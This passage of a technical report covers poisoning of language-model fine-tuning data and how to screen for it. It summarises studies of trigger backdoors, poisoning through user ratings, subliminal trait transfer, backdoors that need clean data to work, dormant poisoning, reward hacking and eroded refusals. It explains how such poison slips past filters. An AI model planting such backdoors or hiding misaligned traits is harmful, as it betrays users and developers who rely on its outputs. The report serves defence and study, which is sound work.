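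Attackers may also want to give the model a false belief or bias that every user sees, such as making a support assistant recommend one courier to all customers. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. But an evaluation can detect a bias only if it covers the relevant subject. *PoisonForge* (2026) trained 12 open models to name a chosen entity during one particular task. Their scores on three general benchmarks differed from the original models' scores by 1.0 percentage point on average and by at most 3.4.

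An attacker may instead want to weaken the model's safety training in general, so that it complies with more harmful requests from anyone. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, and also use the term for the opposite fault, in which the model refuses harmless requests. Drift can also happen by accident. In their tests, fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples could damage a model's safety training. So if the support assistant refuses less often after an update, that alone doesn't show that anyone poisoned the batch.

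### Poisoning with ratings alone

A user can change what a model treats as true just by prompting it and rating its replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with only this access. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to state a false claim some of the time, then gives high ratings to the replies that contain it.

The team simulated logs of such conversations rather than attacking a live service. They mixed these logs with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and used them to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They trained it with KTO, which resembles DPO but learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual responses instead of preferences between pairs. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples came from the attacker.

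On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false description 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The attack also made the model more likely to use code that connects to a website without checking the site's identity. It chose this code in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open coding tasks. Its scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed.

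For financial news, 100 poisoned examples were enough to produce a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when the training data also contained 10,000 ordinary examples. That many poisoned examples would make up 0.5% of the support company's batch of 20,000. If the company picked its batch at random from the 50,000 rated conversations, an attacker would have to rate about 250 conversations to get 100 of them in.

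But the multiple-choice figures overstate the effect users would see. Without answer options, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the insecure code was easier to plant because the model had already learned the pattern and only had to use it more often. This is a concern for the support company, whose assistant has already learned how to promise a refund or waive a fee.

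The training method may also matter. Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal test with DPO and describe the effects as comparable, but they report much lower rates, 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open questions.

### Whether the number or the share matters

A larger batch is safer if an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, because the attacker has to supply more examples. But if the attack needs a fixed number of examples, a larger batch gives no protection, and may make the attack easier because it includes data from more people.

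Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the training text they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor still worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

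Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a weekly update. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the backdoor's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The same pattern appeared when they trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard benchmarks were close to those of unpoisoned models.

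Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern with ratings. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, and ordinary feedback doesn't cancel them because it pushes in mostly unrelated directions.

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more data. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this with their credential-stealing backdoor, in 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but more were needed than in the earlier study. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. Successful runs became common from about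 1,000.

Near that threshold, the result depended on the random seed, a number that sets, for example, the order of the training examples. In four runs that differed only in their seed, the backdoor worked on 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another. All four ended with almost the same training loss, so monitoring the loss would not have revealed the backdoor.

Clean examples also helped to hide the backdoor. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did, only 7 of 27 appeared that rarely, and the rest were easier to notice.

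Other work from 2026 gives a less regular picture:

- Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, needed far fewer examples. They poisoned 2% of the 4,500 refusals in a set of 24,500 examples, which is 90 examples, and the trigger then unlocked harmful answers more than 90% of the time.
- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 100 poisoned examples to make models reveal their other training data almost word for word. The attack worked about equally well with 2,500 training examples and with 10,000. For the support company, that other data would be customers' conversations.
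- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found less to worry about at low doses. When at most 0.01% of the pretraining data was poison, the trigger worked on no more than 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training. These were single runs.
- *ToxScreen* (2026) found no steady pattern across aims and model sizes. A backdoor that made models misclassify text worked almost every time on models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, which was the model most easily trained to stop refusing.

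No number of poisoned examples is therefore safe in general. A developer could measure how many it takes to plant one behaviour in its own model, but a different behaviour may take fewer.

The share does matter for damage to overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the text used to train models and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts clean text less well. The results fitted a power law:

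Δ ≈ C εᵃ

They prove that in a simple, smooth model of training the exponent a would normally be 2, so doubling the share of poison would roughly quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and length of training. A bigger clean batch is a real obstacle to an attacker who wants to make the support assistant generally worse, but a much smaller one to an attacker planting a backdoor.

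### How harmless-looking text can carry a trait

A poisoned example doesn't have to contain anything objectionable. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed every answer that wasn't a plain list and trained a second copy of the model on the rest. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

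The effect also occurred with misaligned behaviour, meaning answers that express harmful aims. The team trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it misaligned more generally, and then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on number lists the first model generated. About 10% of the second model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for the controls. The rate was about 8% when the copy was trained instead on the first model's worked solutions to school maths problems, filtered to remove wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

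The trait passes from the first model to the second because they start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues consider a first model that has taken one small training step towards some goal. They prove that if the second model then takes a small step to imitate the first's output, on any text, that step will almost always move it towards the same goal. Transmission mostly failed between different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point. It also failed when a model only read the lists in its prompt, so asking a model to inspect the text is unlikely to reveal the problem.

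Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model trained to prefer wolves named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with an empty prompt, close to its 8.9% before training.

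This offers the support company limited reassurance, because Nief and colleagues did find the effect under conditions like its own. The company trains adapters, uses much the same system prompt every day, and fills its batches with replies written by its own assistant. It should therefore record which model wrote each training answer, even when the answer looks harmless.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

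The experiments on the number and share of poisoned examples suggest that clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. However, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the backdoor worked only when the training data also included clean examples.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for users who gave the name Michael. These lists contained no German. Without the instruction, the same model wrote similar lists for users who gave another name or no name. The team then trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked them ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story.

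A copy trained on 5,000 of the poisoned lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

Adding data also makes training longer, so they trained another copy on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken. That copy still never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time. Removing the names from every example reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings they tried, so the model needed something that distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

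They also kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the mixture. With no poison the rate was 0%. It rose to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the peak came at 35%, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact position of the peak.

#### Bird names and reward hacking

Two further experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In one, the poisoned examples paired Michael's requests for a bird with outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America*. Earlier research had found that training on such names can make a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B did this in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 examples with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%. The smaller Gemma-3-4b-it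 reached 77.3%. The team found that the language model judging the answers was lenient.

The other experiment concerned inoculation prompting, a safety technique for when developers have to train on examples of bad behaviour. They openly ask for the behaviour in a system prompt, hoping the model will link it to that prompt and not show it elsewhere. Here the bad behaviour was reward hacking on small tasks, and the model's only goal, according to the prompt, was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary prompt.

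Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 4.3% of the time under the inoculation prompt before training, and 6.7% after it was trained only on the reward-hacking examples. When those examples made up 20% of the training set, the rate was 15.7%. The model trained on that mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under the ordinary prompt, so a test that used only that prompt would have missed the change. Each training set had 970 examples, and the rates after training are the highest each run reached.

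The type of clean data also mattered. The misalignment rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the similar tasks, and 6.0%, no higher than with the poison alone, when maths problems replaced them. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. A support company's batch is mostly one kind of task, so its ordinary conversations could provide the similar clean examples that make such a backdoor work.

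#### A possible explanation

When every training example involves both Michael and a list of numbers, the examples don't show which of the two goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model mostly links German to the lists, which are the larger feature of the text. Ordinary conversations have no lists, so the habit doesn't show. The clean lists don't go with German, which makes Michael the better predictor of it.

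They express this as a regression model, which predicts the fraction L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present in an ordinary conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the trait with the trigger. Because the task is the larger feature, a is much smaller than c.

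With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and the result stays at 0.03. These figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the constants were not measured independently, so the agreement does not test the explanation.

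The formula also fails in some cases. It predicts that poisoned examples alone will never have much effect, but Gemma-3-4b-it began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 of them without clean data. The formula also leaves out the number of examples processed at each training step, which affected the results. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, one of three runs reached 30% and the other two stayed at 0%. When the team processed fewer examples per step, all the runs stayed at 0%. With so few poisoned examples, adding more clean data eventually weakened the effect again.

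#### How far the result extends

These results come from two language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, trained on poison the researchers made themselves, and from a small image classifier that behaved the same way. Nearly all the runs used LoRA. In the German experiment, Gemma-3-4b-it also learned the backdoor when the team trained all its weights, which would not be expected from Nief and colleagues' results, but in most of those runs it lost the backdoor later in training. Clarke and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning of larger models.

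The result is compatible with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters most. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the training answers openly showed the planted behaviour, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The new result concerns weaker, indirect poison. A suspicious group of such examples may have no effect when a developer trains a test model on it alone, but still cause harm as part of the full batch. Any filter that examines data in isolation could therefore miss it.

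### What repeated updates give an attacker

Most poisoning experiments give the attacker a single training run to poison. The support company trains 52 times a year, and after each release the attacker can type the trigger and see whether it works. The company can't run the same check, because it doesn't know the trigger.

Repeated attempts matter because success near the threshold is partly luck, as the differences between otherwise identical runs show. If each weekly attempt had an independent 5% chance of producing a working backdoor, the chance of at least one success in 52 attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent. A filter that caught one would probably catch similar ones, but an attacker who could see the results might improve. Faster update cycles shorten the wait for results, and if the model learns during the conversation, the attacker can see the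 result in the same session.

An attack through ratings could also reinforce itself. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has to get the model to produce the false claim before upvoting it. If one update makes the claim slightly more common, the next week's conversations will contain more replies for the attacker to upvote.

Small contributions can also add up if the company keeps every batch and retrains on all of them. At 20 poisoned examples a week, the total reaches 1,040 after a year, although they never exceed 0.1% of the data. That is more than the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues needed, though they used a different model and task. If the company instead trains each adapter from the same clean base on only that week's batch, the count restarts from zero every week.

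When each adapter continues from the last one, weeks of clean data may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw slow weakening when they continued pretraining on clean text. Sanderson and colleagues found that such a decline can be misleading. They poisoned the supervised stage of training and followed it with clean preference training, using either DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights.

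They then repeated the experiment with poison in both stages, using the same trigger. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals in the supervised stage and 1% of the preference pairs in the second stage brought the success rate close to 100%. With PPO, poison in the preference data alone had little effect even at 5%, but it revived the backdoor from the supervised stage. Testing the poisoned data from either stage alone would have suggested that the attack was harmless.

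These were stages of one training process, not successive weekly updates, but the risk is similar whenever an adapter inherits weights from earlier ones. If the support company discovers a poisoned batch from two months ago, eight clean batches since then are not enough reason to trust the current adapter. It is safer to retrain without the poisoned batch, starting from weights that predate it.

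## Screening a batch before and during training

The support company has 50,000 rated conversations a week and needs only 20,000 for a batch, so it can discard anything doubtful. It should run the least demanding checks first, which leaves fewer conversations for the more demanding ones. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned conversations among the 50,000, or 0.5%. If the company picked its batch at random, about 100 of them would get in, as many as Hillel and colleagues needed to shift a model's answers about financial news.

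### Accounts, duplicates and bursts

The first check limits how many ratings one account can contribute. It needs only an account number on each rating and costs almost nothing to run. Hillel and colleagues found that ordinary feedback does little to dilute one user's malicious ratings, so this limit matters. With a limit of two ratings a week, an attacker would need 125 accounts to plant 250 conversations in one week. The company could make those accounts more expensive by counting only ratings from customers with a real order. It should also limit each account's running total, because two ratings a week add up to 104 a year.

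Account limits don't stop someone who controls many accounts, and they work poorly for contractors. A contractor limited to 1% of the batch could still write 200 examples, and some of the successful attacks described earlier needed fewer. A second person should check a sample of the work from contractors and dataset suppliers.

Duplicate detection finds conversations with the same or nearly the same wording, and burst detection finds unusual numbers of conversations on one subject in a short time. Both checks take minutes. They could catch a careless version of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, whose prompts told the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement. Searching for exact copies would not be enough, because the attack worked at least as well when the prompts varied in wording. A patient attacker can also avoid a burst by spreading the conversations out, since 250 spaced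 evenly over a week add only 1.5 an hour to the usual 298.

Bursts can have innocent causes too. If a courier loses a lorry-load of parcels, hundreds of customers will complain in similar words, and the assistant should learn from some of those complaints. The company should therefore keep a few examples from each burst and have someone look at the rest before deleting them.

### Classifiers and model judges

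A content classifier scores each conversation for problems such as abuse, private data or dangerous advice. A model judge checks for the same problems using a written rubric. Both methods require running a model on all 50,000 conversations. They are good at finding openly harmful text, but they miss examples that look acceptable and still make the fine-tuned model worse.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a judge model with 8 billion weights to grade the safety of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset. They removed the worst 20%, trained a small Qwen model on the rest, and attacked it by adding specially optimised text to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% when they trained on the whole dataset. Because nobody had planted poison in Tulu 3, the experiment tested whether the judge could find ordinary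 examples that weaken safety by accident.

A judge can also read a whole dataset and predict what it will do to a model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular fault, such as deception or sycophancy, and compared the forecasts with real training runs. They scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher risk to a case where the fault appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 50%. Frontier models that simply answered the question scored between 48% and 65%.

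A more structured method scored 80%. One model searched the dataset and reported suspicious patterns, and another rated how strongly and how broadly those patterns encouraged misbehaviour. A formula then combined these ratings with how often the fault appeared in other training runs and in the model before training. The ratings also helped a classifier find harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Removing flagged examples from a real dataset usually improved the resulting models' performance on multiple-choice questions, but led to little improvement in open-ended conversations.

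This method would work poorly on small amounts of poison. In the datasets that mixed harmful examples into real training data, at least 10% of the examples were harmful, which is 20 times the share in the support company's example. The model that searched each dataset typically read 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples. If it read 200 random conversations from a batch with 0.5% poison, it would find one poisoned conversation on average, and none 37% of the time.

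### Comparison with earlier batches

The company can also count topics, phrases, refusals and thumbs-up ratings, and compare the totals with those of earlier weeks. This takes little work and doesn't require knowing what the poison looks like. If a normal week has 2,500 ratings on refund conversations, 250 poisoned ones would raise that count by about a tenth. The increase might stand out in a quiet week but not during a sale.

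Combining two features makes the comparison more sensitive. For example, thumbs-up ratings for replies that promise a refund might double while the number of refund conversations hardly changes. Poison spread over many subjects would still be hard to find.

Slow poisoning is even harder to detect, because each poisoned batch becomes part of the baseline for the next. So the company should compare each batch with an old one that its staff have inspected closely, as well as with last week's.

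### Outliers and clusters

Some filters examine how the model responds to an example rather than its text. One group of methods turns each example into a list of numbers and looks for a small, separate cluster. CUBE takes these numbers from the model's internal activity, while GraCeFul takes them from gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the weights. Clustering works poorly when there are too few poisoned examples to form a clear group.

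GradSentry avoids this problem by scoring each example separately. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, take the gradient of the model's output layer and break it into independent directions of change. They keep the 16 largest, with sizes σ₁ to σ₁₆, and calculate:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ

The score is 0 when one direction accounts for all the change and 1 when all 16 contribute equally. Clean examples tend to score low because they mostly reinforce what the model already does. A backdoor example also teaches the model to link the trigger to the reply, which spreads the change over more directions.

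The tests of GradSentry covered four kinds of trigger on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. GradSentry found every poisoned example, even when the share fell to 1%, the lowest tested. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion weights, so screening 50,000 conversations would take between 17 and 42 minutes.

False alarms are a bigger problem. On entirely clean datasets, GradSentry flagged 2.8% of examples on average and 10.6% on the worst dataset. GraCeFul averaged 20.6% and CUBE 26.6%. At these average rates, in a week without an attack, GradSentry would raise about 1,400 false alarms, GraCeFul 10,300 and CUBE 13,300.

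The perfect detection rate was also measured on a narrow kind of poison, in which every answer ended by telling the user to click a malicious link. GradSentry detected an attack that Zhao and colleagues designed to evade it, but that attack used the same ending. Reddy and colleagues point out that such filters depend on a trigger and a fixed reply, and that some harmful data has neither, such as insecure code that makes a model misaligned more generally. Zhao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether GradSentry would find poisoned ratings.

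### Data attribution

Data attribution estimates how far each training example moves the model towards a particular behaviour. Suppose t is an example of the behaviour, z is a training example, and L is the penalty that training tries to reduce. A training step of size η on z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient. For a small step, this changes the penalty on t by approximately:

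−η ∇L(t) · ∇L(z)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on z lowers the penalty on t, which makes the behaviour in t more likely. More elaborate methods, called influence functions, also correct for the curvature of L.

A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so screening large datasets with gradients used to take too much computation. Reddy and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion weights, took gradients only from its last four layers, and compressed each one heavily. They processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, 50,000 examples would take 26 minutes on one GPU, although long conversations would take longer.

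They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% on the Qwen model, from 38% to 30% on a Llama model, and from 48% to 41% on an Olmo model. Other abilities usually changed little. This is useful protection against accidental damage, and a company with 30,000 conversations has enough data to make the same cut. But it should check what it is deleting, because the method seemed to remove many simple, direct answers, which are often what customers want.

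Finding a small number of planted examples is much harder. In a separate test comparing insecure code with closely matched secure code, the team's method scored the insecure example higher 60% of the time for one model and 86.5% of the time for another. Even at 86.5%, about 6,700 clean conversations would rank above a poisoned one on average.

Attribution also needs an example of the bad behaviour, and before training the company may not know what to look for. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a behaviour the model already shows and traces it back to examples the researchers planted, since real datasets don't have labels showing which examples caused a behaviour. Attribution is therefore better for investigating a known fault than for screening a new batch.

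Training data attribution results need checking. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that highly ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of examples' influence corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting those examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture. The direct way to confirm that suspected examples caused a behaviour is to retrain without them and see whether the behaviour disappears.

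### What a good filter lets through

Suppose the company's filters together catch 95% of poisoned conversations and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. On average, they catch 237.5 of the 250 poisoned conversations and miss the other 12.5. They also flag 497.5 of the 49,750 clean ones. Only 32% of the 735 flagged conversations are poisoned, because clean conversations are so much more common.

The company can discard all 735 flagged conversations and still have more than 49,000 left. But someone should read a sample first, because 100 of them would include about 32 poisoned ones and reveal the attack. A week without poison would produce about 500 flags, so the company should also investigate a jump to 735.

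If the company then picks its 20,000 at random, about five of the 12 will end up in the batch. The successful attacks described earlier used far more, between 90 and several hundred. *SAFER* (2025) cites successful attacks on preference data that poisoned 0.5% of the data or reversed 0.3% of the labels, which would be 100 or 60 examples in this batch. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new preferences may need many of them, but also an attack that reverses a small number of carefully chosen labels. Five poisoned conversations in one batch would probably have no noticeable effect, though nobody has established a safe number.

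Five poisoned examples a week matter more if the company retrains on all its old batches, because they add up to about 260 in a year. The attacker could also send more ratings, but getting 90 poisoned examples into one batch would take about 4,100 of the week's 50,000 ratings, and account limits and burst detection would have a good chance of stopping that many.

The 95% detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation, because the company can measure it only on kinds of poison it already knows. If the filters don't recognise the kind an attacker uses, nearly all 250 conversations may pass, and the batch would then contain about 100 poisoned conversations again. Adding a second filter helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Two filters with independent errors and a 95% detection rate would let through fewer than one of the 250 on average, but two judges that read the same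 text will often make the same mistakes.

### Trial training on part of a batch

A more direct check is to train a temporary adapter on part of the batch and test how it behaves. If the company splits the batch into ten parts of 2,000 conversations and trains an adapter on each, it processes as many examples as in one full training run, but it also has to test ten adapters. It should divide the batch by source, for example by contractor or sign-up date, because a random division would put about ten of the 100 poisoned conversations in each part, which may be too few to have any effect.

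Part of a batch can look harmless on its own but still plant a backdoor when the model trains on the full batch, as in the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues. The company should therefore train separately on the suspect part, the full batch, and the full batch without that part. The difference between the last two runs shows what the part contributes.

Leaving out each of the ten parts in turn would take as much training as nine full runs, so this test makes most sense for a new supplier or a group of conversations that another check has flagged. Near the threshold for a successful attack, chance can decide the result, so the company should repeat the runs with different random seeds. The test prompts should also include anything that distinguishes the suspect part, such as a supplier's standard greeting, because it could be the trigger.

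### Lookahead Defense

These checks look for problems in the batch, so they miss dormant poisoning attacks, which are a risk for companies that build on downloaded models. In such an attack, the supplier trains the model to behave safely at release and to become harmful after someone fine-tunes it on clean, ordinary data.

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, October 2026) describes Lookahead Defense, which exploits the attacker's need to make the released model look safe. The developer records that safe behaviour before training and then discourages any training step that would weaken it.

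The record contains 50 examples, each with three parts:

- a harmful request from a public safety benchmark, such as a request to install software from an untrusted link;
- the released model's response, usually a refusal;
- a harmless version of the request, such as opening the software's official download page, which the model writes itself.

The developer keeps an example only if the model responds differently to the two requests. For each example, the training program calculates how unlikely the recorded response is after the harmful request, ℓ(release), and after the harmless one, ℓ̃(release). Both are the same kind of penalty used in supervised fine-tuning, so a higher number means a less likely response.

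At every training step, the program makes a temporary copy of the weights and moves it in the direction that the batch suggests. It then calculates both numbers again for eight of the 50 examples and adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

penalty = μ × average of [max(0, ℓ(preview) − ℓ(release)) + max(0, ℓ̃(release) − ℓ̃(preview))]

The first term applies when the model becomes less likely to refuse the harmful request, and the second when it becomes more likely to refuse the harmless one. For example, if the number for refusing the harmful request rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the first term is 0.2, and if it falls to 0.4, the term is zero. The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty and was 100 for the language models. A step that causes neither problem goes ahead as normal.

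The team poisoned three language models and fine-tuned them on school maths problems:

| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with Lookahead | Harmless requests refused with Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 61.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.0% | 82.5% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Maths scores with Lookahead stayed within two percentage points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. In four models that carried out actions on a computer, ordinary fine-tuning led to harmful actions in 64.5% to 93.9% of tests, compared with 0% to 14.2% with Lookahead.

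A simpler defence is to mix the 50 recorded examples into the training data. On Qwen3-4B, this also stopped the harmful answers, but the model then refused 44% of harmless requests, compared with 2% for Lookahead. The preview's main advantage is therefore that it preserves ordinary helpfulness. The preview also adds little time. On a model with 3 billion weights, each step took 3.16 seconds, compared with 2.71 to 2.98 for four other defences.

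For a company that updates its model repeatedly, the most relevant experiment trained Qwen3-4B on maths, then medical questions, then code. Without a defence, the share of harmful answers rose from 61.5% to 64.5% and then 73.0%. With Lookahead and the original record, the figures were 1.0%, 1.0% and 1.5%. With a new record made before each stage, the final figure was 4.5%. Three stages are few compared with 52 weekly updates, but the company has no obvious reason to replace a record that works. Keeping the original also prevents gradual changes in the model from becoming the new standard.

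The defence depends on the quality of that record. When the team replaced half the responses with harmful ones, harmful answers from the language model rose only to 3.0%, but harmful actions by a model that reads screens rose from 6.4% to 49.1%. The record also covers a limited range of risks, so a support company would have to add its own cases, such as a demand for a refund without an order, paired with a valid refund request. Even then, the defence might not stop the model from learning a false belief about a courier, which has little to do with refusing requests.

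The team tested models with up to 8 billion weights and used only harmless fine-tuning data, so the results don't show how well Lookahead would resist a poisoned batch. Lookahead also has drawbacks when used on a model that was never poisoned. After maths training, a clean Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers was zero with Lookahead and 9.5% without it, but with Lookahead it refused 9.6% of harmless requests instead of 3.6%, and its maths score was about two points lower.

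### What a clean result means

Three 2026 studies found that some harmful training data can survive screening: *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues), *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues), and an October study by Anthropic researchers. The company therefore has to audit the trained candidate model even when every check on the batch finds nothing.

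## Training the update without losing earlier behaviour

A batch that passes every check can still damage the model, because training on it changes weights that other abilities depend on. Losing earlier abilities while learning new ones is called catastrophic forgetting. Training optimises only the fit to the batch, so if a week's conversations are mostly about lost parcels, nothing in the process protects the way the support assistant cancels subscriptions.

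An average score can hide the loss. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, split the change in a model's average success rate into two parts:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

For each question, the attained gain is the model's best success rate so far minus its starting rate, and the unrecovered loss is that best rate minus its current rate. Training a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on competition maths produced an attained gain of 28.2 percentage points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5. The average success rate still rose by 10.7 points, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the loss.

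### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Refusals are among the easiest behaviours to lose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on ordinary, harmless datasets made models less safe, though harmful datasets reduced safety more.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, it began to plan the robbery.

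The kind of training data made a large difference to refusals. Across seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 adapter runs, Dolly, another general dataset, in 18, and a set of coding instructions in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after adapter training on the same maths problems, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no change in that model. A dataset's type is only a rough guide to its effect on safety. Support conversations contain helpful answers to all sorts of requests, which makes them more like Alpaca than like maths problems, so the support company should expect some loss of safety.

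The loss also comes early. In a typical run that weakened refusals, harmful compliance eventually rose 22 points, 9 of them in the first 25 of 200 training steps, which covered 200 examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed only 100 harmless examples to raise unsafe answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The damage was about the same when they chose examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, so better screening is unlikely to solve the problem.

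The training doesn't seem to erase the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two kinds of request using the original model's internal activity. They then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, it typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals.

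Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut unsafe answers by 50% without any training, and a few safety examples restored the refusals. The damage is therefore fairly easy to repair, but tests of the model's knowledge won't detect it.

### Continuing from the last update or restarting

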